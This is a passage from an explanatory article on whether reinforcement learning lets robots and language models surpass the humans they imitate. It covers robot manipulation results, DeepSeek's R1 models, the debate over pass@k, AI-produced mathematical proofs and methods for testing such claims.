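The company's method, Recap, combines demonstrations, takeovers and rewards. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) start with a vision-language-action model and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. They also train a critic to estimate how many steps remain until the robot finishes its task. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed run receives a large extra penalty, so quick, successful runs score highest.

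The critic makes it possible to judge an action before the run ends. If V is the critic's estimate of future reward, the *advantage* of what the robot did over the next N steps is

A = (reward over the N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the critic predicts that the task will take 100 more steps, so V is −100. Ten steps later, it predicts 80 more. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, because the predicted number of remaining steps fell by 20 in only ten steps. If the robot had instead picked up a part at a bad angle and the critic then predicted 130 more steps, the advantage would be −10 − 130 + 100 = −40. The bad grip is penalized even if the robot doesn't fail until it tries to insert the part a minute later.

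The method then goes back to cloning. The software labels each recorded action as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold for the task. The model trains on all the actions, with the label as extra text in its input. When the robot performs the task, the software always supplies the positive label. The model also learns what a bad action looks like from the bad runs, which filtered cloning, from the previous section, throws away.

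Asking for positive actions shifts the robot towards actions that earned positive labels more often, much as filtered cloning shifts a clone towards routes that succeed more often. Asking for positive actions can't introduce a grip the robot has never tried, so the action coverage discussed earlier still matters. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot explores little and relies on the randomness in its own actions and on human takeovers to find new solutions.

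For each new task, the team first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations. The robot then practises while people record whether each run succeeded, and in some runs an operator takes over to correct mistakes. The software labels every correction as positive. After each round, the team retrains the critic and the model on all the data for the task, starting from the general pretrained versions each time so that errors don't build up.

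Amin and colleagues don't expect the takeovers to be enough, because taking control disrupts the task and even an expert can't correct small faults such as moving slightly too slowly. The takeovers fix large mistakes and help with exploration, and the rewards improve the details.

### What practice added

Amin and colleagues tested the method on making espresso with a commercial machine, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. They mainly measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which rises if the robot fails less or works faster. In making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the throughput of the model fine-tuned on demonstrations and cut its failure rate by about half. The final model succeeded in more than 90% of runs on every task except varied laundry.

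Robots folding T-shirts and shorts improved without human takeovers. After two rounds of 300 runs each, their throughput had risen by 50%. Most of this gain came from speed, because the success rate was already close to its maximum. Box assembly needed more data, and each round included 600 autonomous runs and 360 with human takeovers. Its throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level after the second.

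In another test, the researchers targeted a single error by laying a T-shirt out in a way that often led the fine-tuned model to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs, with rewards but no corrections, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time.

They also trained two other methods on the same data. Both had much lower throughput, though one of them, which gives less weight to poor actions, succeeded fairly often. That comparison used only the T-shirts and shorts. The long runs are better evidence that the improvements matter in practice. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

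All these comparisons are between versions of the robot, so they show that the learner surpassed its clone, but not whether it surpassed the people who demonstrated the tasks.

### Fifteen minutes with an Ethernet cable

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison. They concentrated on the few seconds of a task that require the most precision, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw 3 millimetres wide. Updating a model with billions of weights after every attempt would be too slow, so they froze the model and trained a much smaller network to adjust its actions.

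The small network needs the information that the large model has extracted from the camera images. Xu and colleagues therefore add a component that compresses the large model's internal signals into one short list of numbers, the "RL token". They train this component so that a second one can reconstruct the original signals from the list, which means the list must keep most of the information. The list is still short enough for a network with two or three layers to use.

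During practice, the frozen model proposes a chunk of movements. The small actor receives the next ten, which cover a fifth of a second, along with the token and the robot's position, and outputs its own ten movements. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate for its movements, and penalises their squared distance from the proposal. At first the actor could avoid the penalty by copying the proposal, so the software hides the proposal in half of the training examples.

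Chunks help the critic as well as the actor. The precise part of a task takes 250 to 1,000 steps, and the only reward comes at the end, when a person marks the attempt as a success. With chunks of ten steps, the reward has to propagate back through only 25 to 100 decisions. When Xu and colleagues removed the chunks, the learner couldn't reliably match the original model.

They tested the method on driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. Each task took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. Success at inserting the screw rose from 20% to 65%. The original model was already fairly reliable with the two plugs, and training made the robot up to three times as fast at inserting them. When the robot had to do a whole task, including picking up the tools, success was lower because earlier mistakes carried over into the part that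 needed precision.

The strongest evidence of surpassing a teacher comes from the Ethernet cable. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the median number of steps for the precise part, which convert to seconds at 50 steps a second:

| | Median steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 228 | 4.6 |
| Human operators, by remote control | 146 | 2.9 |
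| After reinforcement learning | 66 | 1.3 |

After 15 minutes of practice, or two hours including resets and other delays, half of the robot's runs were faster than every human demonstration in the data.

The robot also behaved differently from its teachers. The original model would approach the port, back away, adjust and try again. After reinforcement learning, the model moved in without stopping, and if the plug caught, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector until it slid in. The previous section found that a clone cannot acquire a skill missing from its recordings. The wiggle is a simple example of such a skill, since none of the demonstrations contained it.

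### Why corrections weren't enough, and why the penalty was

Xu and colleagues compared their method with DAgger by fine-tuning the large model on demonstrations and on the human takeovers from the same practice. On the Ethernet task, DAgger produced a similar success rate but a much smaller gain in speed, probably because every correction came from a person operating the robot at human speed. A model can learn to recover from mistakes by imitating those corrections, but this training does not reward it for moving faster than the operator.

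Another method kept the large model frozen and learned only which random noise to feed it, so that every action was one the model might have produced anyway. The robot often succeeded, but it was much slower than with the new method. The original model rarely acted quickly, so choosing among its actions couldn't make the robot very fast.

Removing the penalty for departing from the proposal was worse, and it reduced performance more than removing any of the other three parts of the method that the researchers tested. Each chunk consists of 140 numbers, and without the penalty the actor had to search all the possible combinations with only a barely trained critic to guide it. Removing the proposal from the actor's input did less harm. The learner eventually did as well on this task, but it learned more slowly and failed more often along the way.

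These results fit the StarCraft experiment, where adding the penalty raised the rating far more than training freely from the clone's weights had. They don't show that a penalty helps regardless of how much the learner practices. With 15 minutes of data, the learner can hardly learn more than small changes to what it already does, so restricting it to small changes does little harm. The comparisons also come from one fairly easy task, and one of the rival methods was at a disadvantage because its original version ran at 10 decisions a second and restricted the robot's movements to a small space.

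### Remote control and bare hands

The Ethernet robot surpassed people operating a robot. An operator watches from outside and moves a pair of arms with simple two-fingered grippers, usually without feeling the plug touch the port, while someone holding the plug can feel it catch and can turn it with their fingertips. Neither project timed people doing these tasks by hand, so the results don't show that the robot plugs in a cable faster than a person can.

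The comparison with operators still shows that the demonstrations aren't the best the robot's arms and cameras can do, and it helps a company decide whether to employ remote operators or let the robot work alone. A factory that now employs people to assemble boxes by hand would need a different test.

Even as a comparison with operators, the result may slightly overstate the robot's advantage. People recording demonstrations have a reason to be careful and consistent, as Zalar was when he recorded his pole-balancing lessons, and they might be faster if asked to race. In the screw task, by contrast, the trained robot clearly surpassed its clone but still failed in about a third of attempts, so it may well have been less reliable than its teachers.

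### Language models with and without worked examples

Language models offer another test of how much human guidance a reinforcement learner needs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published two models that learned to reason through problems at length. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly after the model had learned to predict text. Programs set the rewards by checking whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had separated its reasoning from that answer. DeepSeek-R1 imitated several thousand worked solutions before its reinforcement learning began.

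R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It learned to write longer solutions and to check and revise its own steps, without examples chosen to teach this. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. R1 produced more readable reasoning and scored 79.8%.

The difference between 71.0% and 79.8% doesn't isolate the effect of the worked examples, because R1 also went through a second round of imitation and more reinforcement learning. The results show that the examples weren't necessary for a large improvement. They also suggest that examples are a good way to teach qualities the reward doesn't measure, such as writing in one language.

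R1-Zero, like other language models, began as a clone of human writing, which includes textbooks and solved problems. Despite its name, it therefore started very differently from AlphaGo Zero, and is closer to the AlphaStar learner that started from a clone's weights and then trained freely.

DeepSeek also found that a small model can gain more from imitating a better teacher than from its own reinforcement learning. A model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on the same competition problems after reinforcement learning. Another copy, trained to imitate solutions written by the larger R1, scored 72.6%. Reinforcement learning had been more useful in R1, and the smaller model could then learn from the results by imitation.

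### New abilities or more reliable ones

An improvement from 15.6% to 71.0% could mean that the model has learned to solve new kinds of problems. It could also mean that it now solves reliably what it used to solve occasionally. In April 2025 Yue and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*

Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the models they started from. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models did better. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Imitating a stronger teacher did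 extend that range.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the starting model has a 1% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 80% and the starting model about 1%. With 256 attempts, the starting model solves 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, and the trained model still solves 80%. The trained model is much more useful, but someone who can recognise correct answers could solve more problems by making many attempts with the starting model.

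One reply is that a lucky guess shouldn't count as an ability. The answers in the competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also correct, and the trained models then stayed ahead even with many attempts. However, another language model judged the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had also checked some of the hardest solutions by hand and found valid ones, so guessing explains part of their result but probably not all.

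Another possibility is that the training Yue and colleagues studied was too short or too narrow. ProRL, the 2025 method that periodically updates its reference policy, trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. The model learned to solve some puzzles that it had failed in every attempt before this training, and it improved most where it had been weakest. But on some mathematics tests, the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found. Their result may therefore hold mainly for subjects in which the clone already has a lot of experience.

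In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on text, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two operations. The model went on to solve longer combinations that it had never practised. Training it further to imitate its own correct solutions didn't have this effect. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have taught the model a new skill of combining operations it already knew.

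The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the solution with probability 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 99%, it completes the whole solution 37% of the time. Each step has only become more reliable, but the model can now do something that it could never have done in practice before. A useful definition of a new ability therefore has to limit the number of attempts to what somebody could run and check. Without that limit, reinforcement learning could never give a language model a new ability, because the model already gives every possible text some probability.

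### Proofs that no person had written

By late 2026, language models had solved problems that no human teacher had been able to solve. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly beating a standard approximation method is intractable for many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years working towards a proof. She says that the model invented a "completely new bizarre code" for its proof, unlike the two codes researchers would have expected. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of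 Lean code.

These proofs were not in any record of human mathematicians' work, so the system that produced them clearly surpassed the people whose writing it began by copying. They also make it hard to argue that such models only repeat solutions their clones would have found in a few hundred attempts. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so nobody had to pick a correct answer out of hundreds of separate attempts, although an agent may try and reject many ideas while it works.

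The proofs are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes its results to an internal frontier model. Such a model has learned from far more text than any person could read, and it may also spend a long time checking its work. Some of its success could come from combining facts that no single mathematician knew all of, which a clone can do to some extent without any reward. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test the model from before that training on the same problems, with the same tools and computing time.

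TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the successful results into 372 groups. That is an impressive record on open research problems, but it also means that the model didn't solve most of the problems it received.

The evidence partly supports both sides of the dispute. Short training on familiar problems can mostly improve reliability and reduce variety, as Yue and colleagues found. Longer training can enable a model to solve problems that it couldn't solve before in any practical number of attempts. The proofs are what we would expect if longer training had the same effect with larger models and harder problems, but we can't tell from them how much of the progress reinforcement learning caused.

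### How to test a claim of surpassing

To test whether a learner has surpassed its teacher, an engineer should have both do the same task from the same starting situations. The Ethernet result covers only the final insertion, with the cable already in the gripper. A robot could do better than its teacher at that part and still do worse on the whole task because it drops the cable on the way. In mathematics, this means giving people and models the same list of problems instead of looking only at those the model solved.

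They should also use the same interface, with the same information and the same limits on how fast they can act. Vinyals and colleagues limited how fast AlphaStar could act and gave it a camera view to move around, and a professional player approved the conditions. Without such limits, a program might beat a person just by clicking faster. If the purpose is to replace people who work by hand, the test should instead let them work by hand, and the report should state that the interfaces differed.

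The engineer has to judge the student and the teacher by the same measure, and should choose it before seeing the results. A measure of speed alone can reward a robot for failing quickly. Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while an operator takes 30 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In ten minutes the robot completes 18 tasks and the operator 19, not counting any damage from objects the robot dropped. Some qualities also need a separate measure. Moshkovitz couldn't read the model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without AI help because she found it so badly written, so the model had surpassed mathematicians at finding a proof but not at explaining one.

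The comparison should be with the best teacher, not the average one. AlphaStar was above 99.8% of ranked players, which is a much stronger result than beating the average player, but some people may still have been better. If there are several operators, the engineer can use one set of trials to choose the best and a second set for the comparison. Using the same trials for both would make the chosen operator look better than they are, since some of their lead would be luck. The best human result can also change during the test. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists who had heard rumours of OpenAI's proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own before its release.

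Finally, the number of trials has to be large enough for the size of the difference. Suppose a robot succeeds in 45 of 50 runs and the best operator in 40 of 50. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.07

The robot's lead of 10 percentage points is only about 1.4 times the standard error, so it could easily be luck. With 100 runs each and the same success rates, the lead would be twice the standard error, which is the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously.
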